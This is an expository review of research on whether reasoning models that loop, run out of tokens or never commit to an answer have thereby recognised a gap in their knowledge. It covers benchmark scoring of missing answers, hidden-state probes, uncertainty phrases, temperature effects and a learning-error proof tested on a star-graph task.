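# Whether a reasoning model that never settles on an answer has recognised that it does not know

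## What counts as not answering, and what is inferred from it

A reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Some runs end in a wrong answer, and others end with no answer at all. The model may repeat one sentence thousands of times, switch back and forth between two options, or still be working when the system stops it. Non-commitment here means that a run ends without a usable final answer and without a statement that the answer is unknown.

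When a model never settles on an answer, one generous interpretation is that it has noticed that it lacks the knowledge and is holding back from guessing. Whether that is right depends on what happens during a run, how people count the results, and what "noticed" means.

### How a run unfolds

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the question and everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. To end its reasoning, begin its answer or stop altogether, the model also has to produce the right token, which the decoding procedure must pick over all the others.

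Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The alternative is to sample, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens get through. If p_i is the probability of token i at temperature 1, then at temperature T it becomes

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives restating a point a slightly higher probability than moving on will restate it every time. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) attribute much looping to learning errors that skew the probabilities in this way.

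The reasoning trace is the text that the model writes before its final answer. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, puts its length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The trace and the answer usually share one limit on the number of tokens the model may generate in a run. If the trace uses up this limit, the system cuts the run off before the answer arrives, which is called truncation. The user may then pay for the reasoning without seeing any output. OpenAI recommends setting aside at least 25,000 tokens to begin with.

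### Six ways a run can end

Take an invented question: "In what year did the Ardmoor bridge open? Put the year in a box." The correct answer is 1874.

| Outcome | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Right answer | The box contains 1874. |
| Wrong answer | The box contains 1881. |
| Abstention | "I do not know when this bridge opened." |
| Loop | "It opened after the railway came. But wait, when did the railway come? Before the bridge opened. But wait, when did the bridge open?" and so on to the token limit. |
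| Productive reasoning cut off | The trace has dated the building contract to 1871 and is estimating the construction time when the run hits the token limit. |
| Answer lost in formatting | "The bridge opened in 1874," with no box, so the scoring program finds no answer. |

Loops, truncated reasoning and lost answers all count as non-commitment. The lost answer counts only technically, because the model did settle on a year but the scoring program missed it. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses "commit" in another sense, describing models that never commit to a reasoning path, but it applies this description only to runs that ended in a wrong answer.

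Abstention has to be explicit and appear in the answer. *REIN* (2026), which sorts outputs into substantive answers, explicit statements of not knowing and invalid outputs, looks only at the final answer and ignores any doubt in the reasoning. That rule is sensible because traces contain a lot of doubt that leads nowhere. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) gave models short strings of mixed-script characters that contained no clear request, and published some of the most extreme responses. They chose these examples to illustrate patterns, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is. In one, the trace of GPT-OSS-20B contains the words "Wait, I'm stuck" and then continues in a similar way for about 19,000 tokens. In another, one of Nvidia's Nemotron models wrote that it should ask for clarification, then produced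 another 19,498 tokens of analysis. In the oddest case, Qwen3.5-9B drafted a good reply (the text is unreadable, please send it again), but repeatedly labelled it final and revised it until it ran out of tokens, without ever delivering it.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a loop. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if the same sequence of thirty words or word-pieces appears at least twenty times. *Right On Q* (2026) requires roughly eight consecutive repetitions of some unit of text, or a stuck stretch of at least about 1,000 characters. It excludes a model that redoes the same derivation in new words, although this behaviour looks most like wavering. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that, in the looping runs they analysed, models repeated the same ideas before they repeated the same wording. Looping should therefore include repeating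 a step in other words without making progress, and loop rates based on exact repetition will miss some of it.

A loop also doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examined two pruned models, in which some of the internal connections had been removed to save computation. With 60% removed, around 40% of the traces that never terminated already contained the correct answer, typically within the first eighth or so of the text. Pruning damages a model, so the figure may not hold for intact ones, but it shows that a model can write the correct answer in its reasoning and still never settle on it.

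### How benchmarks score a missing answer

Most benchmarks erase these distinctions. Abstentions, loops, truncated runs and badly formatted answers all get zero, which is also what a wrong answer gets.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect. This prevents a model from raising its apparent accuracy by declining difficult questions. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) grades a mathematical solution as wrong if the model reaches the token limit before giving a boxed answer. *Seeking in Space* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, records repetition, an exhausted token budget and a time-out as "unanswered". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on statistics exams, gives zero both to a model that pointed out that it could not see a necessary image and to a model that returned nothing because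 of a technical error, although it reports how often each occurred. Of the influential evaluations that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

Formatting alone can produce an apparent effect that has nothing to do with what a model knows. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a wrong hint in the prompt would mislead a model. Without the hint, 154 of 400 responses were scored as correct; with it, none of 400 were. But every response scored as wrong contained the correct answer, followed by a citation marker that the prompt had asked for and the scoring program had treated as part of the answer. With the markers removed, all 800 responses were correct.

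*MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about shapes and connections, puts unusable formats and answers that hit the length cap in a separate class and does not treat them as failures of ability. Researchers can also count too much as abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used a grading template whose "not attempted" verdict counts as an abstention, and pointed out that this verdict is the grader's judgement of what a reply contains, not a declaration by the model. For one model, two scores differed by 0.309 points, and 0.273 of that came from whether abstentions were identified by this verdict or by searching the reply's first sentence for an abstention phrase. If "not attempted" can cover a reply that trails off, a high abstention rate may include many runs in which the model never abstained.

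### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

An out-of-distribution question is one unlike those in a model's training data. People often use the phrase to mean "a question the model can't handle", which conflates three situations that have little in common.

A model may fail to settle on an answer because the topic is unfamiliar. If it never learned when the Ardmoor bridge opened, for example, no amount of reasoning will supply the date. *HACK* (2025) offers a workable test, which is to ask the question six times and treat the knowledge as missing if no answer is correct. By that test, the models it studied lacked the knowledge for about 30% of the questions in TriviaQA and about 62% of those in Natural Questions, two large collections of factual questions. Fewer than 6% of questions drew a mix of right and wrong answers, so the test separates what the models know from what they don't fairly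 cleanly, at least for short factual questions.

Or the problem may be hard. A model can have every rule it needs for a competition maths problem and still fail to solve it, or it can start a long division correctly and lose its place at the fortieth digit. More tokens or a better method might help in these cases, but would not help with the bridge.

Finally, the question may have no answer. "A tank holds 200 litres and water is flowing in. When will it be full?" leaves out the rate of flow. Epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to missing knowledge, is the wrong description of this case, because a model that fully understood the question would be quite sure that nobody could answer it.

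Confusing these cases seriously weakens the argument about gaps in knowledge. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 questions, to provoke loops. It contains a hundred examples each of square roots, long division, Newton's method of successive approximation, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, puzzles about who is telling the truth, path planning and logical paradoxes. None of these topics is obscure. A model that loops on long division has met a task too long for it, and one that loops on a paradox has met a question with no consistent answer. Loop rates on LoopBench may be very informative about where reasoning fails, but they can't establish what a model does when it lacks a piece of knowledge.

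### From a missing answer to a recognised gap

The flattering reading rests on an inference with three steps:

1. Where a model lacks the knowledge a question needs, it loops or otherwise fails to settle.
2. It does not give a wrong answer there, although a wrong answer would be easy to produce.
3. So it has registered the gap, and its failure to answer is how it acts on that.

The conclusion is the strong claim that non-commitment is a form of gap detection. Gap detection means registering that one lacks the knowledge or ability a question needs, and acting accordingly.

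No published paper seems to defend the whole inference, though readers could draw it from some published results. The closest is Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Self-Awareness of Large Reasoning Models' Capability Boundaries*. They observe that models facing hard questions may loop repetitively until the available context runs out, and they conclude that reasoning models "are aware of what they cannot solve". The strong claim is easy to infer from these two statements, but Zhang and colleagues don't make it. Their "unsolvable" problems are ones where the model's final answer was wrong, so much of their evidence concerns the outcome that step 2 rules out. They also propose monitoring the model for signs that a question is beyond it and then changing course, because otherwise it carries on. This suggests that the model has the information but fails to act on it. Duan and colleagues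 describe looping models as stuck at an impasse, "unable to derive a solution yet unwilling to terminate", which is almost the opposite of holding back.

The inference is still appealing. A language model can always produce a plausible year for a bridge, so if it produces none, something must have stopped it. Recognising that it does not know the year would explain this.

Each step has a weakness. Step 1 is plausible for hard problems but needs separate evidence for unfamiliar topics. Step 2 is vulnerable to selection, because a collection of runs without answers cannot contain wrong answers. Testing it requires starting from questions the model lacks the knowledge to answer and counting every outcome, including confident errors. Step 3 assumes that only recognition could explain the pattern, but at least three other explanations are possible. Learning errors and low temperatures could trap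 the model in a loop. Uncertainty could trigger fallback behaviour (what a model generates when it has no well-supported continuation, such as repetition or invention), in which case failing to answer could be a reliable sign of uncertainty without the model recognising anything. Or the model could still have been working towards an answer when it reached the token limit.

### Three grades of gap detection

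Someone who accepts the inference still has to decide which of three claims they mean by "the model has recognised that it does not know". Evidence that establishes the weakest claim does not settle the other two.

**Information about likely failure is present inside the model.** The claim is that a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a question, differ between questions it will go on to answer and questions it will fail. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations. A convincing probe would have to work on kinds of questions that were not in its training data, and to beat a classifier given only surface features, such as the length of the question and the exam it came from. Otherwise it may only have learned to tell school arithmetic from olympiad problems, which can be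 done from the wording alone. To be evidence about non-commitment in particular, it would have to predict missing answers separately from wrong ones. Even then, it would show only that an outside observer can extract the information, not that the model recognises it is likely to fail.

**That information causes the missing answer.** Showing that the signal predicts the loop isn't enough, because a hard question might produce both without one causing the other. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) separates registering difficulty from allocating effort, and a model could register difficulty while something else governed the length of its trace. Testing for causation requires holding the question fixed, strengthening or weakening the signal inside the network, and counting how many runs then end without an answer. Weakening the signal should produce answers, including some wrong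 ones, on questions where the model used to loop. Strengthening it should produce loops where the model used to answer. An unrelated change of the same size should do neither, a necessary check because any large enough disturbance can break a model. These results would be a substantial finding, but they would not establish recognition, because a state can cause an outcome in a system that recognises nothing, as when too much current blows a fuse.

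**The model represents that something is missing and can report it.** The internal state has to represent something like "what this question needs is missing", rather than "this is going badly". It should therefore appear for unfamiliar topics in any subject and any phrasing, but not when a question is only long or badly posed. When asked directly whether it has the knowledge, the model should give an answer that depends on this state and changes when researchers alter it. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" in a trace fall far short of this standard, because human writing is full of them and a model can reproduce them whatever its internal state. Appropriate action would be stronger evidence, for example if a model with a search tool looked up the date of the bridge but asked for the tank's rate of flow.

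These claims don't build on one another quite as neatly as their order suggests. A model could accurately report that it lacks a fact and then loop for an unrelated reason. The strong claim therefore requires both the causal claim and the claim about representation to be true of the same internal state.

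## The view that a model fails to answer because it has recognised a gap

Most of the evidence for this view comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of whether reasoning models know the limits of their own ability. They tested four models with public weights: GPT-OSS-20B, QwQ-32B, and two models trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model attempted about 120 competition mathematics problems once, using greedy decoding. Half of the problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The token limits were generous, from about 32,000 for QwQ-32B to 128,000 for GPT-OSS-20B. The single attempt determined whether a problem counted as unsolvable for that model.

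### Doubt in the trace

If a model recognises that it can't solve a problem, the wording of its reasoning trace might change. Zhang and colleagues therefore listed the conversational phrases that each model uses while reasoning, and kept those whose frequency best predicted whether the final answer was right. They then classed phrases such as "I'm confident" and "that's solid" as confident, and "I'm stuck", "not sure" and "wait" as uncertain.

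Two percentages measure how well the tone near the end of a trace matched the result. "Can %" is the share of solved problems on which confident phrases outnumbered uncertain ones. It ranged from 80.2 to 97.6 across the four models, so they sometimes sounded doubtful about problems they solved. "Cannot %" is the share of failed problems on which uncertain phrases outnumbered confident ones, and it was 100 for every model.

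Two further indicators follow the tone through the trace. Zhang and colleagues divide the trace into stages and measure the density of uncertain phrases, U(t), and of confident phrases, C(t), at each stage t. ConfDiff is the share of stages so far at which doubt is ahead:

ConfDiff(s) = (1/s) × (number of stages t ≤ s with U(t) > C(t))

ConfCurv is the share of stages at which U − C, the gap between the two densities, has a negative second difference (the next value minus twice the present value plus the previous value). For example, a gap that runs 1, 3, 4, 4 levels off and has second differences of −1 and −1, while one that runs 1, 2, 4, 7 accelerates and has second differences of +1 and +1. A high score on either ConfDiff or ConfCurv predicts failure. With thresholds fixed before the test, ConfDiff classified 86.2% of problems correctly and ConfCurv 85.1%.

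### A signal before the first word

Reasoning that has already gone wrong could explain the wording, but it less easily explains the probe results, because the probe reads the model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. For this test, Zhang and colleagues added about 1,500 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and about 1,500 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions across many subjects. A linear classifier was about 97 to 99% accurate at separating the problems each model would solve from those it would fail.

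They then built two monitors that act on these signals. The expression monitor tracks the tone of the trace. Once doubt passes a threshold, it prompts the model again with an instruction to be brief. The hidden-state monitor reads the activations before the reasoning begins. If it predicts failure, it starts the model's output with prepared text that describes the question as "beyond my capability boundary" and introduces an outline of fewer than ten steps.

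At a limit of 4,096 tokens, the better of the two monitors for each model cut token use on failed problems by 62.7 to 93.6%, and accuracy fell by no more than 3.1 percentage points. Across all problems, both solved and failed, the same monitors cut token use by 16 to 42%. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated the shortened answers more readable and less misleading than the originals for all four models, but slightly less helpful for GPT-OSS-20B.

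Proponents of gap detection can argue that the signal isn't a by-product of a failed derivation, because it is present before the reasoning starts. It is also accurate enough for a monitor to stop work on hopeless problems while losing very few that the model would have solved. Once reasoning begins, the model's wording becomes doubtful on exactly the problems it fails. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an exam candidate who sees at a glance which questions to skip, or who tries a few steps and gets discouraged. On this view, a model that keeps hesitating may have registered the gap but never been trained to report it.

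Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation*, report behaviour that fits this account even better. They gave 200 AIME problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small relative of the models above, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 113 problems and got 96.5% of those right. On the other 87 it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. Among the hardest third of the problems, all 18 finished runs were correct and none of the 41 unfinished ones was. The model almost always either solved the problem or did not finish, as one would expect if it held back whenever it could not solve a problem.

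### What the uncertain phrases measure

The perfect "Cannot %" score is less impressive than it looks because it rests on a small number of failures. The models solved between 56 and 77% of the competition problems, which leaves roughly 30 to 55 failures for each model. A score of 30 out of 30 is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

Zhang and colleagues selected the phrases for their ability to predict wrong answers, which would be circular if they had selected and tested them on the same problems. In a revised version of the paper, they repeated the analysis with separate sets of problems for choosing phrases, setting thresholds and testing, and the results barely changed. So the phrases do predict failure on new problems, but this does not show that they express recognition of a gap. For GPT-OSS-20B, the most predictive phrase was "wait", which reasoning models write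 whenever they check a step.

Looping alone can also produce this result. In one published trace, QwQ-32B repeats a passage that includes the words "Maybe the answer is 121, but I'm not sure". Every repetition adds a "wait" and a "not sure" to the count. If a model gets stuck in a loop for a reason other than recognising a gap, and the repeated passage contains a hedge, the end of its trace will score as highly uncertain. Counting each repeated passage once, or stopping the count where the repetition begins, would avoid this.

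A model can also express doubt and still answer. In another published trace, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B tries to work out the expected number of regions into which random chords divide a disk. It notes that its formula gives impossible results in small cases, calls the approach flawed, says it isn't entirely confident, and then answers 67. The correct value is 204. This is the paper's best example of a model that states evidence of its own failure. It is a problem for the strong claim because the doubt is explicit and specific, yet the model doesn't withhold an answer.

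### Reading the question or reading the dataset

This probe could have learned only to tell school arithmetic from harder material. The models solved over 90% of GSM8K and under 10% of HLE, so a classifier that made only this distinction would score above 90% on those two sets.

Probes do pick up such differences. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) trained probes to distinguish types of reasoning, such as deductive and inductive, using 250 questions for each type, with each type drawn from a different benchmark. The probes reached 100% accuracy. But the benchmarks match the reasoning types only loosely, since a science question, for example, may call for several types at once. The perfect score therefore suggests that the probes had learned to identify which benchmark a question came from.

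Zhang and colleagues ran controls to test this objection. A classifier given only each question's benchmark scored between 63 and 67%, and one given surface features, such as length and notation, scored between 56 and 72%. Both scored far below the probe. But the benchmark result is puzzling, because on the pooled data, guessing "solved" for every GSM8K question and "failed" for every HLE question should be right more than 90% of the time. A score near 65% must come from a sample with a different balance, or from a classifier that used that information poorly, so this control does little to answer the objection to the headline figure.

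Tests within a single benchmark are more informative, because a classifier can't predict failure there by recognising which dataset a question came from. Zhang and colleagues balanced solved and failed questions so that guessing would score 50%. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, reached 90 to 96% accuracy within HLE and 72 to 89% within GSM8K. This is the study's best evidence for the view. The drop on GSM8K suggests that some of the original accuracy came from telling the datasets apart, but accuracy was still well above chance.

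However, the samples behind these figures are small. When only about a tenth of 1,500 questions belong to the rarer class, balancing the classes leaves about 300. Zhang and colleagues kept a fifth of those for testing, or about 60 questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all eight probe scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which would fit a test set of sixteen questions. HLE also mixes subjects and answer formats. A model is more likely to get a multiple-choice question right by luck, so a probe could do well partly by recognising the format.

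Zhang and colleagues also trained the probe on HLE and applied it to other benchmarks, where it flagged between 90.5 and 100% of the failed GSM8K and AIME problems. These figures don't establish that the probe transfers well, because they leave out how many solved problems it flagged. A classifier that had learned from HLE to predict failure every time would score 100%. The researchers report false-alarm rates of 4% or less for their main experiment, but those rates don't show how the HLE-trained probe behaves on GSM8K.

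### Difficulty in general and difficulty for this model

Even within one benchmark, a probe might read how hard a question is for anyone. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how much a score can owe to difficulty. The measure in that paper is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts concern the same problem, then

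AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between problems)

With a single attempt at each problem, λ is zero and the pooled score reflects only the ranking of problems. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that predicts success from the first four tokens of a trace, and it scored 0.849 across problems. On 22 problems with 256 attempts each, the same probe scored 0.496 within problems. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor scored 0.873 using only whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, without the question or the trace.

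Zhang and colleagues made one greedy attempt per problem, so the formula applies to their probe with λ at zero. More attempts would not help, because the activations at the last token of the question are the same in every attempt. The probe therefore can't distinguish a run that will loop from a run on the same question that will finish, and what it detects does not explain why a model sometimes loops on a question and sometimes answers it.

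This does not rule out gap detection. Whether there is a gap in knowledge depends on both the model and the question, so a signal of it should be the same across attempts. Supporting the view requires evidence that the signal reflects what this particular model can do, beyond what everyone finds hard. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* with about 4,000 competition problems, using student results to measure human difficulty. They trained probes on activations from before the answer begins in several models, including GPT-OSS-20B.

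The probes predicted both kinds of difficulty, but they predicted human difficulty better. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with human difficulty was between 0.83 and 0.84 at every level of reasoning effort tested. The correlation with the model's own success rate was 0.58 at low effort and 0.40 at high effort. A predictor based on the words in the question had correlations of only 0.42 and 0.25 with that success rate, so the activations contain information beyond the wording. The probes' predictions also matched the model's results better than human difficulty did. GPT-OSS-20B's activations therefore contain some information about whether the model will succeed, but much clearer information about what students find hard.

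On three mathematics benchmarks, the average AUROC of the linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as reasoning effort rose. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so the information may become harder to extract rather than disappear. These scores are still far below what Zhang and colleagues report for the same model. They report an accuracy of 98%, which would normally go with an AUROC close to 1. The two studies define success differently, and Lugoloobi and colleagues took a majority vote over five attempts. But much of the gap is probably because Lugoloobi and colleagues also scored each benchmark separately.

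The label "unsolvable" is unreliable when it is based on one greedy attempt. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) distinguishes a capability gap, where the model can't recover even from a fresh start, from a near miss, where it could still have reached the answer from every point tested along the way. A single attempt doesn't show which of these occurred, so a probe trained on such labels learns to predict failed attempts, including some on problems the model could have solved.

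### Right answers or none

None of these probes specifically predicts non-commitment, since a failed attempt in these studies is usually a wrong answer. Oladri and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a run would finish, using only AIME problems so that it could not infer the outcome from which dataset a problem came from. They read the activations after 150 tokens of reasoning in each of the model's 28 layers. The best layer gave an AUROC of 0.608, with a spread of 0.080 between test portions. This overstates the probe's performance, because it is the highest of 28 scores and because the method replaces any score below 0.5 with one the same distance above it. Across nine positions in the trace, the activations scored 0.035 higher on average than surface features such as repetition, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). With 200 problems, the study could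 easily have missed a moderate effect, but its results give very little support to the idea that the model registers a gap and that this decides whether it finishes.

It remains to explain why that model was always either right or unfinished. A token limit can produce this pattern even if the model isn't holding back an answer, provided that attempts heading for a wrong answer run longer than the others. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern at a limit of 4,096 tokens, where between 97 and 100% of the failed problems ran out of tokens, so almost every result was either a right answer or an unfinished run. When they gave the models their full limits, no run overflowed. The failed attempts took 5,000 to 6,000 tokens on average and ended in complete, wrong answers.

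In the study that offers the most support for recognition, all four models gave wrong answers once the token limit allowed it. This counts against the second step of the inference, that a model does not give a wrong answer when it lacks what the question needs. The published loop from QwQ-32B is hard to reconcile with this result, unless the model eventually broke out of it or the trace comes from a shorter run. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may be different, because its finished runs averaged about 4,100 tokens and the limit was 10,000. Some of its unfinished runs were probably loops that would never have ended. Running the same 87 problems to 32,000 tokens would show how many of them would have ended in wrong answers.

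A fixed gap in knowledge also seems unable to account for all 87. Oladri and colleagues reran the 200 problems with the same settings to record the activations, and 124 runs finished, so at least eleven problems that had not finished the first time did so the second. The model's knowledge was the same both times, and because decoding was greedy, the changes probably came from tiny numerical differences in the computation.

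### What the models can report

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, none of the four models abstained by default on a problem it went on to fail. The abstention rate stayed at zero when Zhang and colleagues told the models that some problems might be beyond them, and that in such cases they should admit this and give an outline. Adding a hidden-state monitor raised the rate to between 97 and 99%, but a separate classifier judged when to abstain, and the monitor's software supplied a prewritten admission for the model to continue from.

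Even with the admission already written at the start of its output, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes began the outline, then rejected it and went back to solving the problem at length. If the model had recognised the gap internally and lacked only a way to state it, the prewritten admission should have been enough.

In a more direct test, GPT-OSS-20B judged whether its own finished answers were correct. It rejected 46% of its wrong answers and 57% of its right ones, so its verdicts on these problems were misleading. The test was limited to one model and one true-or-false prompt, and it covered the correctness of answers rather than missing knowledge. Still, a linear classifier could predict failure from this model's activations, while the model's own reports showed no sign of using that information.

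Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) finds that language models generally overreach on tasks beyond their capability, and that their most common failure is a plausible but wrong derivation. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues found in *Thinking Out Loud* that reasoning models said "I don't know" significantly less often on factual questions, and suggest that such models may be less aware of where their knowledge ends.

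The study by Zhang and colleagues supports the weakest of the three grades of gap detection, that information about likely failure is present inside the model before it starts to reason. It is still unclear how much of that information concerns the model's own ability rather than the difficulty or source of the question, though the results of Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that some of it does. Zhang and colleagues did not test the causal claim, because they did not strengthen or weaken the signal inside the network. The self-checks of GPT-OSS-20B count against the model having a state that represents something missing and that it can report. In their revised version, Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They call the signals "predictive correlates of eventual failure", concede that these may partly reflect difficulty, and offer the exam candidate only as an intuition, not as evidence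 that the models have anything like human self-awareness.

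## The view that loops come from learning errors and decoding

Language models got stuck in repetition long before anyone trained them to reason. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) drew wide attention to the problem. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a figure from that work: 73.66% of greedy continuations ended in repetition. Those models were continuing passages of prose, which has no single right answer, so not having the answer can't be why they repeated themselves.

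Looping became less of a problem as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues suspect that the training text is the cause. Reasoning traces are full of backward steps, such as rechecking a result, restating the question or starting again, and a model trained on them learns to do the same. DeepSeek-R1 often returns to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored, which researchers call rumination. On the learning-error view, a model gets stuck on these backward steps without recognising that there is anything it does not know.

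### Loop rates in nine open models

Pipis and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested nine open models on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. They ran each problem twenty times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping only if the same thirty tokens appeared at least twenty times, to avoid counting ordinary repetition. When they relaxed the rule to ten tokens appearing ten times, QwQ-32B's loop rate under greedy decoding rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long algebraic expression that the solution needed more than once.

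All nine models looped under greedy decoding, and looping fell as the temperature rose. Smaller models in a family looped more. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32B version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on traces written by QwQ-32B, a method called distillation. This student model looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, its teacher, looped in only 4%. A student that copied its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to what the student failed to learn.

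Looping was also more common on harder problems. The researchers took the five easiest and five hardest problems from each of four exams, measuring difficulty by accuracy at temperature 0.8. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% of its attempts at the easy ones.

These comparisons also fit the view that a model loops when it recognises a gap in what it knows, because the student can do less than its teacher and most often lacks what it needs on hard problems. The effect of temperature is harder to explain on that view. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 largely stops the loops but does not change the model's weights, so the model knows exactly as much as before. Many reasoning models also become more accurate, so they were able to solve at least some of the problems they looped on.

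Phi-4-reasoning and its variant Phi-4-reasoning-plus are harder to explain, because they looped more on the easy problems. Pipis and colleagues found in the responses that the models often worked out the answer, started to present it, and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." The models get as far as presenting an answer more often on easy problems, so they have more chances to loop there. The researchers consider this explanation preliminary, and it covers only one family of models. Still, a gap in knowledge can't explain a loop that starts after the model has found the answer.

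### Why an easy step can beat the right one

Pipis and colleagues use a short proof, their Proposition 3.1, to explain why imperfect learning so often produces repetition rather than some other mistake. They consider a point in a solution where the writer of the training text takes an easy step, such as restating a fact, with probability p, and otherwise takes the step that advances the argument. The easy step is the same in every problem, but the advancing step is different in each of n equally common situations.

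Now suppose that the learner can't tell these situations apart. It must use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step, and q₁ to qₙ for the advancing steps. Training pushes the model to give high probability to whatever the writer did next, by minimising the average negative logarithm of that probability. Averaged over the n situations, this loss is

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

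The probabilities have to sum to 1. Under that constraint, the loss is lowest when each probability is proportional to the weight in front of its logarithm. The weights are p, once, and (1 − p)/n, n times. They already sum to 1, so the best probabilities equal the weights:

q₀ = p, and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n for each advancing step

The probability of advancing is split among several steps, while the easy option is a single step. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has probability 0.30 and each advancing step has 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the most likely individual step, so it takes the easy one, even though the advancing steps have a combined probability of 0.70.

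The switch happens when p is greater than (1 − p)/n, which means n is greater than (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.3, that threshold is about 2.33. If the learner confuses two steps, each gets a probability of 0.35, and greedy decoding still moves forward, though only by guessing between them. If it confuses three, each gets about 0.23, and greedy decoding takes the easy step. A loop follows if the easy step leads back to the same choice with the same probabilities.

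Sampling at a higher temperature makes loops less likely. In the example with five steps, the easy step comes up 30% of the time at temperature 1, 48% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2. But at every temperature, the right step is only as likely as each of the four wrong ones. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap, because raising it gets the model out of a loop without teaching it which step is right.

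They apply the result to language models by treating a step as a short run of tokens that carries out one move in the reasoning. They also call the pattern "risk aversion", although the learner in the derivation doesn't weigh risks and only matches the frequencies in its training text as closely as it can.

### A network that never picks a path

Pipis and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave this way by adapting a path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan used in 2024. The map, called a star graph, has a hub with five spokes, each a chain of points that ends at a different tip. A separate starting point leads only to the hub. The network receives a list of all the connections, the starting point and the tip it has to reach, and writes out a walk. The labels are shuffled for every puzzle, so memorising a route does not help.

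The training walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Away from the hub, the forward step is easy to learn because only one connection leads on, and the network can look it up in the list. At the hub, five connections lead on, and the right one depends on which spoke contains the goal. A network of about 85 million parameters is large enough to represent the solution, but training did not find it. By the proposition, the network should therefore give each spoke a probability of 0.14 and the jump back 0.30.

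Under greedy decoding, the network usually shuttled between the start and the hub instead of choosing a spoke, so it reached the goal on only 5.48% of puzzles. Choosing a spoke at random would have succeeded on 20%. Sampling greatly reduced the shuttling, but accuracy rose only to about chance. The training walks never went down a wrong spoke, so the network had learned to take the same spoke again after every jump back, which effectively gave it one guess.

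In another version, the training walks sometimes tried a wrong spoke before returning. A network trained on these walks reached the goal on about 72% of puzzles at temperature 1, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the hub, then stopped without choosing a spoke. When the researchers shortened the spokes, which made the choice at the hub learnable, the loops almost disappeared.

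This network's outward behaviour matches what the strong claim predicts, but the proposition explains it without assuming that the network recognises its ignorance. The network proceeds normally where it has learned the way, stalls at the one point where it hasn't, and gives no answer even though a guess would score better. Nobody trained it to register ignorance, and its training walks contain no way to express it.

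The probability of jumping back helps distinguish the two accounts. If the network held back because it had detected a gap in its knowledge, one would expect this probability to rise at the hub. Over repeated visits, it stayed close to 0.3, the frequency of such jumps in the training walks, and in the version without wrong turns it generally drifted down. The network jumps back because each alternative is less likely.

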